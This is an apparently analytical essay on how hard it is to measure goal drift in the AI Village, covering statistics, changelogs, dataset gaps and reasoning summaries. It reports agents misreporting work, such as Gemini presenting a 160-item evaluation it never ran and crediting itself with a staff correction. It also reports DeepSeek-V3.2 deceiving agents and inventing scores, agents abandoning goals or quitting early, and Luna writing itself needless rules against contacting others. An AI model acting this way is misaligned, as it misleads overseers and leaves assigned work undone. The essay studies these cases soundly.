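Sage assigned 16 goals in 2025, and its dataset lists about 45 in all. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on all of the 2025 goals, and Gemini joined the first one partway through. Because most goals ran only once, the effects of task and date can't be separated. For example, the OpenAI agents neglected their blogs in November 2025, but the Village had no earlier blogging goal for comparison. They may have become less attentive by November, or they might have neglected a blog just as much in May.

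Sage has returned to a few tasks. The charity fundraiser ran twice, with entirely different main participants. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5* describes that agent trying to maximise profit from a merchandise store, much like the 2025 contest, but the agent joined in June 2026 and has no earlier attempt to compare. AI Digest's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes a reporter whose goal resembles that of the breaking-news contest earlier in 2026, except that the reporter covers the Village itself and success is measured in views. The most useful repeat would be to ask Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a shop again, since it is the only contestant from 2025 still in the Village.

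Free time is the closest thing the Village has to a recurring goal. AI Digest's timeline for 2025 lists four holidays from May to August when the agents could do as they liked, then similar weeks in late August and October. These periods allow a rough check of how Gemini's behaviour changed.

Before the merchandise contest in which it published its plea for help, Gemini spent part of the June holiday looking for technical support and accidentally tweeted its password. It then spent three days debugging Firefox from the command line. AI Digest reports that during a free-choice period in February 2026, Gemini spent two days failing to build a simple email tool and wrote up the failures as a study of "the Friction Coefficient".

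On both occasions, eight months apart, Gemini spent days on technical faults when it could have done something else. This suggests its preoccupation with faults was fairly steady, even though its explanations for them became more elaborate. But two occasions aren't enough to measure a trend, and some of the faults may have been real. In February, for example, Gemini asked Sage to reset its computer because windows kept reappearing after restarts.

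Earlier goals also affected what the agents did in the free periods. In the May holiday, the agents moved on from writing a story to planning the event that became their next goal. They spent the July holiday fixing their merchandise stores after discovering that their T-shirts came in only one size. In both cases, the agents carried over plans or unfinished work in memory.

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients try two treatments in turn, because the first may still be affecting them when the second begins. Researchers usually leave a gap between treatments and vary the order. The Village has no such gap, and every agent gets the goals in the same order. If an agent behaves oddly during its tenth goal, the cause could be the goal itself, the memory of the ninth, or months of accumulated experience. Only the last two could be drift, and they would need different remedies.

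The individual goals of 2026 are better suited to studying one agent, because the task stayed the same for months. According to AI Digest, DeepSeek-V3.2 pursued relationships with outside agents from 6 July to 6 November, so one could compare how often it invented scores in July and in October. But it also met new agents and received corrections from others during that time, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its memory.

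### Changes of rules

Sage's accounts differ on when visitors lost access to the chat. Tekofsky puts the closure midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025. Binksmith says all viewers could write in the chat from April to August. A visitor was writing in the chat again on 17 July, so perhaps Sage closed it during the contest, reopened it afterwards and closed it for good in August.

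The date the chat closed matters for the memory claim. Gemini published its plea on 9 July, which by Tekofsky's account was shortly after it lost the visitors who could correct its mistakes. If the chat had stayed open until August, the visitors' absence couldn't explain the plea, and the error log in Gemini's memory would be a more likely cause.

The agents' working day also grew, from two hours in April 2025 to three in July and four in October. By early July 2026 it was eight hours, according to AI Village. An agent that always spent 10% of its time on spreadsheets would have gone from 12 minutes a day on them to 48. Two weeks of neglecting a goal meant 20 working hours in spring 2025 and 80 in summer 2026. Researchers should measure episodes in active hours or actions, not in days or weeks.

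Longer days also make it harder to tell how much Sage intervened. Binksmith's count of one to four steering messages was for a 20-hour week, and a later version of his FAQ on the AI Village newsletter repeats the count but lists an eight-hour day. If the staff kept sending the same number of messages over a 40-hour week, the agents received half as much steering per hour, which alone could lead to longer detours.

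By April 2026, Sage had split the agents into two chat rooms. The #best room holds the most capable agent from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus the best open-weight model, and the #rest room holds the others. An agent can therefore move to #rest because its company has released a better model, and it may then pick up other habits from the weaker agents it works with. The rooms are also poor controls for each other, because Sage assigns agents by capability.

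Some rules apply to only one model family. Binksmith says the team gave the Gemini agents extra reminders about clicking because those agents kept making the same mistakes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked less after that, the cause could be the reminders rather than experience, unless the improvement began before they were added.

Nudges can similarly hide a tendency to stop working. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early and returned to work only after repeated automatic nudges. A later fall in idle time would show that nudges work, but the agent might still be just as inclined to stop early.

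The memory claim is also complicated by a day in May 2026 when Sage asked the agents to reconsider how they used memory. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut their internal memories by 93% and 95% that day. A researcher tracking the length or tone of those memories would find an abrupt break, but Sage's request prompted it.

Chat activity is one example of how a rule change might appear in the data. AI Digest's profile of o3 lists messages per hour for agents that overlapped with o3 in 2025. Its profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a later list, which includes an agent that joined in July 2026. Six agents appear in both lists.

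| Agent | Messages per hour, earlier list | Messages per hour, later list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 1.0 |

These are the same agents, so the fall can't come simply from arrivals and departures changing the average. If each agent had drifted separately, some would probably have become more talkative. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. A shared cause is more plausible, such as the separate rooms, the longer day or the switch to individual goals, which gave the agents less to coordinate.

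These figures call for some caution because AI Digest doesn't say exactly which periods they cover. Gemini averaged 21 messages an hour over its whole time in the village, so its later figure must cover a short period or leave out many messages. Even so, a researcher who saw only GPT-5's numbers might conclude that it had become withdrawn, when agents from three companies were sending fewer messages too.

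### What the changelog can separate

The dataset includes a dated changelog meant to address this problem. AI Digest explains that the Village's code isn't public, so outsiders can't see when Sage changed it. The changelog covers prompt edits, new and removed tools, model upgrades, and changes to memory and the roster. AI Digest asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

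One can mark each logged change on a graph of an agent's behaviour. If the agent starts sending fewer emails on the day a prompt edit forbids them, the edit is the obvious explanation. If its behaviour shifts gradually over weeks with no logged change nearby, drift becomes more plausible. The dataset also gives start and end times for village goals, and for some individual goals, so one can check for a change of task in the same way.

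But Sage often changed several things at once, and the changelog can't separate their effects. On 18 July 2025, a new goal and a longer working day began together. On 18 August, three agents joined just as the games contest started. On 22 October, two days into the poverty goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 joined and the day grew from three hours to four. If the agents became less focused that week, the changelog wouldn't show which change was responsible.

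Sage could easily fix this for future changes. It could introduce a new rule in the middle of a goal, or apply it to a random half of the agents first and to the rest a week later. If only the first half's behavior changed that week, the rule would be the likely cause. The agents talk to each other, so some of the effect might spread to the other half, but the result would still be clearer than if all the agents got the rule on the first day of a new task.

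Other changes can be missing from a changelog. A company may update the model it serves under an existing name without telling Sage. The internet changes too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which Tekofsky co-wrote, surveys tests in which agents do long tasks in real settings, including the Village. It warns that the same test is no longer comparable a year later, because agents can find more information online each year. In the Village, some of that information is about the agents' own past, including the pages from their old campaigns.

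### The three claims against the record

The memory claim is the least vulnerable to changes of model, because it concerns what happens to one agent. Gemini's memory filled with interface errors, which could plausibly have contributed to its later complaints. But the merchandise contest required a lot of clicking, which Gemini was bad at, so errors would have accumulated quickly even if its memory hadn't influenced how it interpreted them. Gemini was also chasing interface faults during the June holiday, before the contest began. Memory may well have strengthened the habit, but "continuous drift" implies a steady change, and Sage has not measured Gemini's behaviour at regular intervals.

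The claim that proclivities overrode instructions is well supported if it means only that agents sometimes did something other than what Sage had asked. The words "developed" and "over time" are harder to support. Tekofsky's examples for each company come from different agents, and several showed the behaviour early on. GPT-5 made a spreadsheet at the start of its first goal, and Claude Opus 4 claimed more than 50 benchmark tests within about ten weeks of joining. She adds that AI companies clearly don't intend such quirks, but an unintended quirk can come from training and be present on the first day. Her contrast between early and late 2025 compares generations of models and doesn't follow any agent from its arrival, so it doesn't show that an agent's quirks developed over time.

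The claim about many agents has a different weakness, which is that the number of agents that have ever left a goal can only go up, and it rises faster as the Village grows. Suppose every agent has a constant 5% chance each month of starting a long detour. The staff would expect to see a new detour about every five months with four agents and more than one a month with 27, even though no agent had become more likely to start one.

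Sage's two named examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, avoid this problem because each stayed for a long time. But neither clearly shows a change in goals. Gemini returned to its assigned goals after it dropped its belief in an adversary, and DeepSeek was already inventing scoring systems in its early months.

First-day behaviour is a useful check on the other agents. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that the agent wrote dozens of essays within two days of arriving, and later ran other tasks until the numbers became absurd. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes an agent that quickly finds something to count and then produces as much of it as possible. When agents like these join, obsessive counting becomes more common in the Village even if no agent drifts.

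### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Researchers could improve comparisons over time without a new experiment by including only agents present throughout and reporting each one separately instead of averaging them. This would remove the composition effect, but not the effects of changes in tasks, rules and the other agents present. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the longest record, followed by GPT-5, which joined in August 2025.

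To hold the task steady, Sage could give the agents the same short exercise every three months, such as spending a day listing one product in a shop, with the same instructions and working hours each time. Agents get better at an exercise they remember, so a fresh copy of each model, with an empty memory, should do the exercise on the same day. If the old agent and the fresh copy both did worse in October than in July, something in their surroundings had probably changed. If only the old agent did worse, its history would be the better explanation.

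Several fresh copies would be needed, because two copies of a model can behave differently by chance. Kapoor and colleagues note that when researchers run a long test only a few times, the differences between runs can be larger than those between agents. One fresh copy that stays on task therefore wouldn't show that an old agent went off task because of its memory.

The cost would be modest. Binksmith put the Village's compute and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month in June 2026, when more than 15 agents were running four hours a day, which is roughly $8 per agent per hour. Ten fresh copies working for 20 hours each would cost about $1,600, although some models are much more expensive than others. A bigger obstacle is that companies retire old models, after which nobody can run fresh copies of them.

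Swapping memories between agents would show whether a behaviour comes from the memory or the model. Suppose a model is off task 10% of the time with an empty memory and 40% with an old agent's memory. If the same memory raises another company's model from 10% to only 15%, most of the first model's 30-point increase comes from the combination of that model and that memory. Researchers should also test an equally long memory from an agent without the problem, because any long text might distract a model.

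*Is this machine playing?* used such controls in an experiment with 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, placed on separate but identical simulated islands. Each copy had 30 hours, a body it could move, and no assigned task. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, but its memory files persisted. All 13 had the same model, instructions and starting point, and none could talk to the others.

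The copies still developed different histories. Eight reached the island's highest point. One never stepped onto a raised platform and drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. If the experimenters had run only that copy, they might have concluded that the model preferred drawing and couldn't climb. Sage could make the same kind of mistake, because it has only one copy of nearly every model in the Village.

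The experimenters then gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks and compared them with 13 copies that had blank memories. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two tall towers, compared with two of the copies. The experienced agents moved an average of 10.3 objects to the highest point, while the copies moved 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

To find the cause, the experimenters deleted individual pieces of knowledge from an agent's memory. One agent had learned that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. When they deleted every mention of this, its median score fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three tasks did not change significantly. This is much stronger evidence that memory influences agents than the Village can provide, but it concerns only skills and beliefs. The agents had no assigned goal to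 abandon, so the experiment doesn't show that memory changes what an agent pursues.

Some experiments test goal drift directly, but they are much shorter than the Village. In their 2025 stock-trading simulations, Arike and colleagues set the agent's goal and controlled the pressures against it, so they could attribute a departure from the goal to something in the agent's context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same simulation with newer models. Most resisted the pressure on their own, but they often drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This resembles exchanging memories, except that the models received a record of actions instead of notes that an agent had chosen to keep. The result makes the memory claim more plausible, but it does not show that months of an agent's own notes have the same effect.

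### What an existence proof secures

Sage doesn't present the Village as a controlled experiment. Tekofsky calls its events existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can happen, and warns that another run might have turned out entirely differently. Kozobarich calls the Village "closer to a field site". Kapoor and colleagues defend this kind of work, arguing that one well-documented run can give early warning of something that standard tests miss.

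This is a good defence of many of Sage's findings. If a company said that its agents would never neglect a goal that appears in every prompt, a single clear case from the Village would prove it wrong, even if the case came from one copy of a model, an odd task or a crowded chat. Developers can also use such a case to design a test. Based on Sage's description of Gemini's error log, for example, they could test agents that begin with a list of supposed bugs.

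The defence doesn't extend to claims about frequency or trends. A few weeks without a failure can't show that a new model has overcome it, even though one example is enough to show that the failure is possible. If GPT-5.2 had stayed on task through five independent goals, the upper 95% confidence limit on its chance of going off task in any one of them would still be 45%. Tekofsky's review uses the Village to track when new models overcome old failures, which requires repeated runs.

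Seeing an agent leave its goal also doesn't prove drift, because drift has to come from the agent's own accumulated experience. The Village shows that an agent can spend days on an abandoned repository or come to believe it has an adversary, but it doesn't show that the agent's experience caused either.

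## What the transcripts record unevenly and what they leave out

In June 2026, Sage gave researchers access to more than a year of the Village's data, so outsiders can now look for drift without depending on Sage's blog posts. Binksmith explained that the agents produce far more than his team can report, and that the team misses a great deal. But the record is much fuller for some agents than for others, because some ran more than a hundred times as long and some wrote several times as much per hour. The text shown as an agent's reasoning may also have a different author in later transcripts than in earlier ones. A researcher who doesn't account for this could wrongly attribute differences in the record to the agents themselves.

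### What the dataset contains

The table lists the main parts of the dataset, with the approximate sizes that AI Digest gives.

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Computer-use turns | 1.14 million |
| Computer-use sessions | 37,000 |
| Events on the activity timeline | 233,000 |
| Chat messages from agents and people | 123,000 |
| Memory entries | 165,000 |
| Messages from agents in the Claude Code scaffolding | 245,000 |
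| Summaries written by language models | 800 |
| Agents | 31 |
| Village goals | 45 |

A turn is one step in an agent's loop. It includes the agent's action, the model's messages, the software's response and a reference to a screenshot. AI Digest recommends that newcomers start with the chat transcript, which is easier to read. However, the chat mostly contains agents' descriptions of their work rather than the actions recorded in the turns.

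Researchers must apply for access and agree not to train AI systems on the data without Sage's written permission. AI Digest adds material about once a week, so copies of the dataset downloaded a month apart will differ.

If agents consolidated their memories about once every 40 actions, as Binksmith describes, 1.14 million turns would produce roughly 30,000 consolidations. The dataset has more than five times as many memory entries. It may store parts of a memory as separate entries, or agents may consolidate more often than Binksmith describes. Researchers should find out which before they count each entry as one consolidation.

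The most important omission is the exact prompts. AI Digest leaves out the logs of calls to the models, although it may release them separately to vetted researchers. An agent's experience can affect its behaviour only through the prompt. Researchers can reconstruct much of a prompt from the agent's memory, the chat and its recent actions, but not the text that Sage's staff wrote, and the changelog only describes edits to that text. If an agent ignores a correction from staff, researchers may be unable to tell whether the correction was still in its prompt.

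AI Digest also removed passwords and access tokens from the text of commands, which protects the accounts but makes some failures harder to study. When o3 tried to repair the poverty website in October 2025, its access tokens lost characters as it copied them, but a researcher can't compare a token with its copy because both now read "redacted". Placeholders replace a small number of screenshots that seemed to contain personal information, though AI Digest says many of these were false alarms. Short labels replace images and long blocks of encoded data inside messages, so a measure of message length will miss some of the data dumps that agents pasted into the chat.

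The memory entries also cover less of what agents wrote down after May 2026, when most agents moved their notes to GitHub. AI Digest doesn't list the GitHub files as part of the dataset. The turns should show an agent opening them, but a search of the memory entries alone would miss their contents.

### Unequal hours

According to Tekofsky, the 12 agents that had taken part after 24 weeks had each run for between 2 hours (o4-mini) and 286 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 had each run for more than 200 hours, and the other eight for 50 or less.

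Suppose nobody saw either o4-mini or the longest-running agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do some particular thing, such as threaten another agent. This tells us much more about Claude. If an agent does something at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*rt*)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when *rt* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/*t*. After 2 hours the limit is 1.5 times an hour, and after 286 hours it is about 0.01 times an hour, or once every 95 hours. With only two hours of evidence, we can't rule out that o4-mini would have done it more than once an hour.

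Agents that run longer are more likely to acquire a reputation for odd behavior. If two agents each did something odd once every 50 hours on average, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 4% for an agent that ran for 2 hours and over 99% for one that ran for 286. An observer might conclude that only the second agent had the habit.

These limits also assume that observers notice every occurrence. If they notice only a quarter, the upper limit is four times as high, or about 0.04 occurrences per hour after 286 hours.

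Assuming a constant rate is a bigger problem, because drift would change the rate. If the rate starts at zero and rises by a fixed amount *a* every hour, the expected number of occurrences in *t* hours is *at*²/2. Setting this equal to 3 gives an upper limit on *a* of 6/*t*², so the rate at the end of the period could be as high as 6/*t*, twice the earlier limit.

The gap widens over longer runs. By November 2026, AI Digest credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2,038 active hours. An agent that followed this rising pattern could go 286 hours without a sighting of the behavior, yet show it about once every seven hours by the time it had run as long as Gemini. A clean record over the first few months is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that changes with experience will behave later.

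Newer agents also accumulate hours faster because the Village's working day has become longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined almost a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro but had run for 1,166 hours by early November, according to AI Digest.

### Unequal output

The same two Geminis show why counts should be compared as rates. They took computer actions at similar rates, 176 an hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 169 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 43,181 chat messages, or 21 an hour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sent 3,330, or about 3 an hour.

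If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complained about a broken tool in 5% of their messages, a search of the chat would find about 2,159 complaints from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 167 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ratio of 13 to one. Dividing by hours reduces the ratio to about seven, and dividing by messages removes the difference. Complaints per hour are useful for judging how much an agent influences other agents, but dividing complaints by the number of times something went wrong is a better measure of how quick it is to blame its tools.

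Tekofsky attributes the agents' chattiness mostly to API speeds and scaffolding, not to the models' decisions. An API is the connection through which Sage's server prompts a company's model and gets a reply. A model that replies in five seconds can send more messages in an hour than one that takes thirty. If a company makes its model faster, the agent will seem more talkative, even though it responds to each prompt as before.

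The dataset comes with a short example program that counts how many times the agents said "genuinely". The Claude agents said it 2.3 times as many times as all the other agents combined. This may well reflect a verbal habit, but the comparison doesn't account for how many words each group wrote. If the Claudes also wrote 2.3 times as many words as the others, both groups used "genuinely" at the same rate.

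Agents that write more give observers more chances to catch them misbehaving. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* calls DeepSeek-V3.2 the most misaligned model in the Village because it had the highest rate of deceiving other agents, as far as Sage could detect. DeepSeek-V3.2 also sent 16.8 messages an hour, the most of the 16 agents in one AI Digest comparison, and it works entirely through text commands, which are easier to search than screenshots. Part of its lead over quieter agents could therefore come from being easier to check, though it may still deserve its ranking, since it awarded itself scores for work that other agents couldn't find.

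### A new voice in the Geminis' reasoning

Researchers can't see every agent's reasoning equally well. AI companies often return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the form of these summaries varies by company. Anyone comparing a Claude model's reasoning with a Gemini model's is therefore partly comparing how the two companies summarise.

The method can also change while the agent stays the same. In February 2026, Kozobarich and Horwitz reported that the reasoning of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had recently taken on a relaxed voice, full of quirky sayings, curses and the phrase "easy peasy". The reasoning now often described problems as simple misclicks, where the agents had previously treated them as attacks. Both agents also began to call the other agents "bots". Yet their chat messages and memories were as dramatic as before and still contained bug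 reports.

Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model had started to summarise the Geminis' reasoning. They saw what they believe were its leaked instructions, which told it to write as if the thoughts were its own. Some summaries also opened with what looked like a reminder of the role, such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today".

This is the most plausible explanation, though Kozobarich and Horwitz present it only as a hypothesis. The change appeared in two agents built on different models, and only in the one kind of text that another model might have written. If the agents themselves had calmed down, their chat would probably have calmed down too.

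They also consider the more worrying possibility that Gemini 2.5 Pro was hiding resentment during a competitive goal. It congratulated the leading agents in the chat, while two of them were called "smug bastards" in the summary of its reasoning. But a summariser prone to swearing could have turned a mild remark about falling behind into an insult. Without the original reasoning, the difference between the chat message and the summary is poor evidence of deception.

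A new summariser can make an agent seem to change when it hasn't. A researcher who measured Gemini's mood from its reasoning summaries would see an apparent recovery in early 2026, only a few months before it wrote the Hostile Environment Manifesto. The switch could also affect Sage's search of the summaries for deception, because the new summariser might mention an agent's intentions more or less often than the old one. To avoid this, researchers could analyse the summaries from before and after the switch separately and check any trend against the agent's chat and memory, which it writes itself.

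### Agents' accounts and the daily summaries

Chat and memory can also be inaccurate. AI Digest warns that agents, especially those built on older models, sometimes misread the screen or misreport what happened. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro once presented an evaluation of 160 items. When GPT-5.5 questioned it, Gemini admitted that it had no way to run the evaluation and had written a script based on its own expectations. If GPT-5.5 had not asked, the chat would contain only a report of a finished evaluation.

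Gemini 3 Pro's memory credits the wrong source for a correction, an error that matters more for drift. The agent had asked a human volunteer to reproduce bugs that turned out to be operator error. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it then recorded that it had debunked them itself through rigorous testing. Its memory left out that Binksmith, a staff member, had corrected it earlier. A researcher who read only that memory would think the agent had learned from its own experience.

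The agents also write long histories of the Village, and later agents may read them. Claude Opus 4.6 built what it called a memory palace, with 44,363 rooms for events, conversations and reflections on memory. Sage found that many of the memories were distorted or missing. In a passage Kozobarich quotes, GPT-5.4 wrote that outdated information "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later." Such a history is useful evidence of what later agents might have come to believe, but not of what happened.

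The dataset's 800 or so summaries inherit these errors, because the models that wrote them could not see inside the computer sessions. For example, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents spent most of their time on the puzzle-game goal in November 2025 fighting deployment bugs and login problems. This may be true, but the agents spent that time in computer sessions, so the summariser had to infer it from what they said. That inference would be wrong if the agents talked about bugs more than they dealt with them.

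The model that writes the summaries has also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's accounts of the 2025 goals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote those of some goals in mid-2026, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profiles from November 2026. If agents seem more obsessive in the later texts, their behaviour may have changed, or the newer model may be more likely to mention it. To help tell which, one could have a single model summarise every period again, including the computer sessions.

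### Which episodes reach the public

Most people know the Village through the few episodes that someone has written up. The AI Village newsletter archive lists 12 posts from late August 2025 to early July 2026. A few are general, such as the FAQ and the review of 2025, but many concern an unusual episode or a colourful agent. The post about the agents' own leader calls that leader "a barking simpleton" in its subtitle. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who wrote one of the 12, say they watched the agents sometimes for research and sometimes just for fun.

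Choosing episodes this way is reasonable for a project meant to interest the public, but it makes strange behaviour look more common than it is. Suppose agents behave strangely in 2% of their working weeks, and a strange week is 20 times as likely to appear in a post as an ordinary one. Strange weeks would then make up about 29% of the weeks covered in posts.

Selective reporting can also make a model appear to drift. After Gemini 2.5 Pro published its plea for help, people had a reason to watch it closely and were more likely to notice and describe its later troubles. The number of published stories about Gemini could therefore rise even if it misbehaved at a constant rate.

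Sage chose the examples in its post on the Hugging Face incident by reading OpenAI's report and looking for observations from the Village that matched it. Sage acknowledges that "hindsight is 20/20", and with thousands of hours of transcripts, one can find matches for many kinds of behaviour. The post also mentions some behaviours that Sage had not seen, such as agents setting aside their goals to work for the good of the whole group, though it adds that further inspection of the data might reveal this.

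### Research since the release

Sage has encouraged others to study the data. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, an overview of its posts and demos, lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data and writing up the findings. It also lists the winners of the Swarmchasing Hackathon under the line "The first known Chinese fleet of agents", which suggests at least some of that work looked beyond the Village.

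AI Village also has a research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Participants can search the existing data for deception or hidden messages between agents, or design better ways of monitoring them. They can also run their own version of the Village on Sage's computing budget if Sage approves the project. Running a separate Village is more useful for studying drift, because it could include the fresh copies that the main one lacks.

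The study most directly about change within one agent is a guest post listed by AI Digest. It presents Gemini 2.5 Pro's time in the Village as a natural case study of "compounding misalignment". This is probably the deeper analysis that Sage cited when attributing Gemini's misalignment to despair. "Compounding" implies that each problem made later ones more likely or more serious. Showing this would require counting the same kinds of conduct throughout Gemini's stay, dividing by its opportunities for them, and ruling out changes in its tasks as an explanation. A natural case study of one agent also can't show what a copy of Gemini without that history would have done.

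*Transect* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, warns that using language models to read transcripts leaves analysts with many choices, which makes results harder to reproduce and audit. Its software has users describe a task's context and the behaviours to look for in a reusable file, and record the labelling model and its settings separately. It then places the labels and the recorded events on one timeline.

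The demonstration covered an evaluation with almost 13 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The Village's turns would contain almost nine times as many even if they averaged only 100 tokens each. At that scale, even an accurate labelling model produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one turn in a thousand as deceptive, it would flag about 1,140 turns that weren't. If there were also 100 deceptive turns and it caught all of them, only 8% of the flagged turns would be deceptive. People would still have to check the flagged turns against the screenshots.

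Some questions need much less work. Binksmith suggests asking which agents over-report success the most. Checking a random sample of one agent's claims from each period could also show whether its over-reporting changed over time. If 20% of an agent's claims were false at first and 30% a year later, checking about 290 claims from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Gemini 2.5 Pro has had more than 10,000 computer sessions, so it has probably made enough claims.

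Few published measures follow one agent in this way. AI Digest's profiles give single percentages, such as how often an agent agrees to requests, which can't show a change. Tekofsky's graph of Gemini's negative words does follow one agent, but it shows a peak at the end of the merchandise contest, not a lasting shift. floomf2653's account of the unpaid loan traces a change in Claude Opus 4.6 in detail, but only over about a day.

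A more promising case is Luna, an agent built on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Its goal in summer 2026 was to reach out to other AI agents, but Sage reports that its memory filled up with rules it had made for itself against bothering or messaging anyone. They were stricter than the rules in its prompt. If they accumulated from Luna's own experience and kept it from contacting agents it was free to contact, this would be drift. Researchers could count the rules in successive versions of Luna's memory and compare the counts with the number of messages it sent. They should also check the chat for warnings from staff or other agents, since a sudden increase in rules after a warning would suggest a cause outside Luna.
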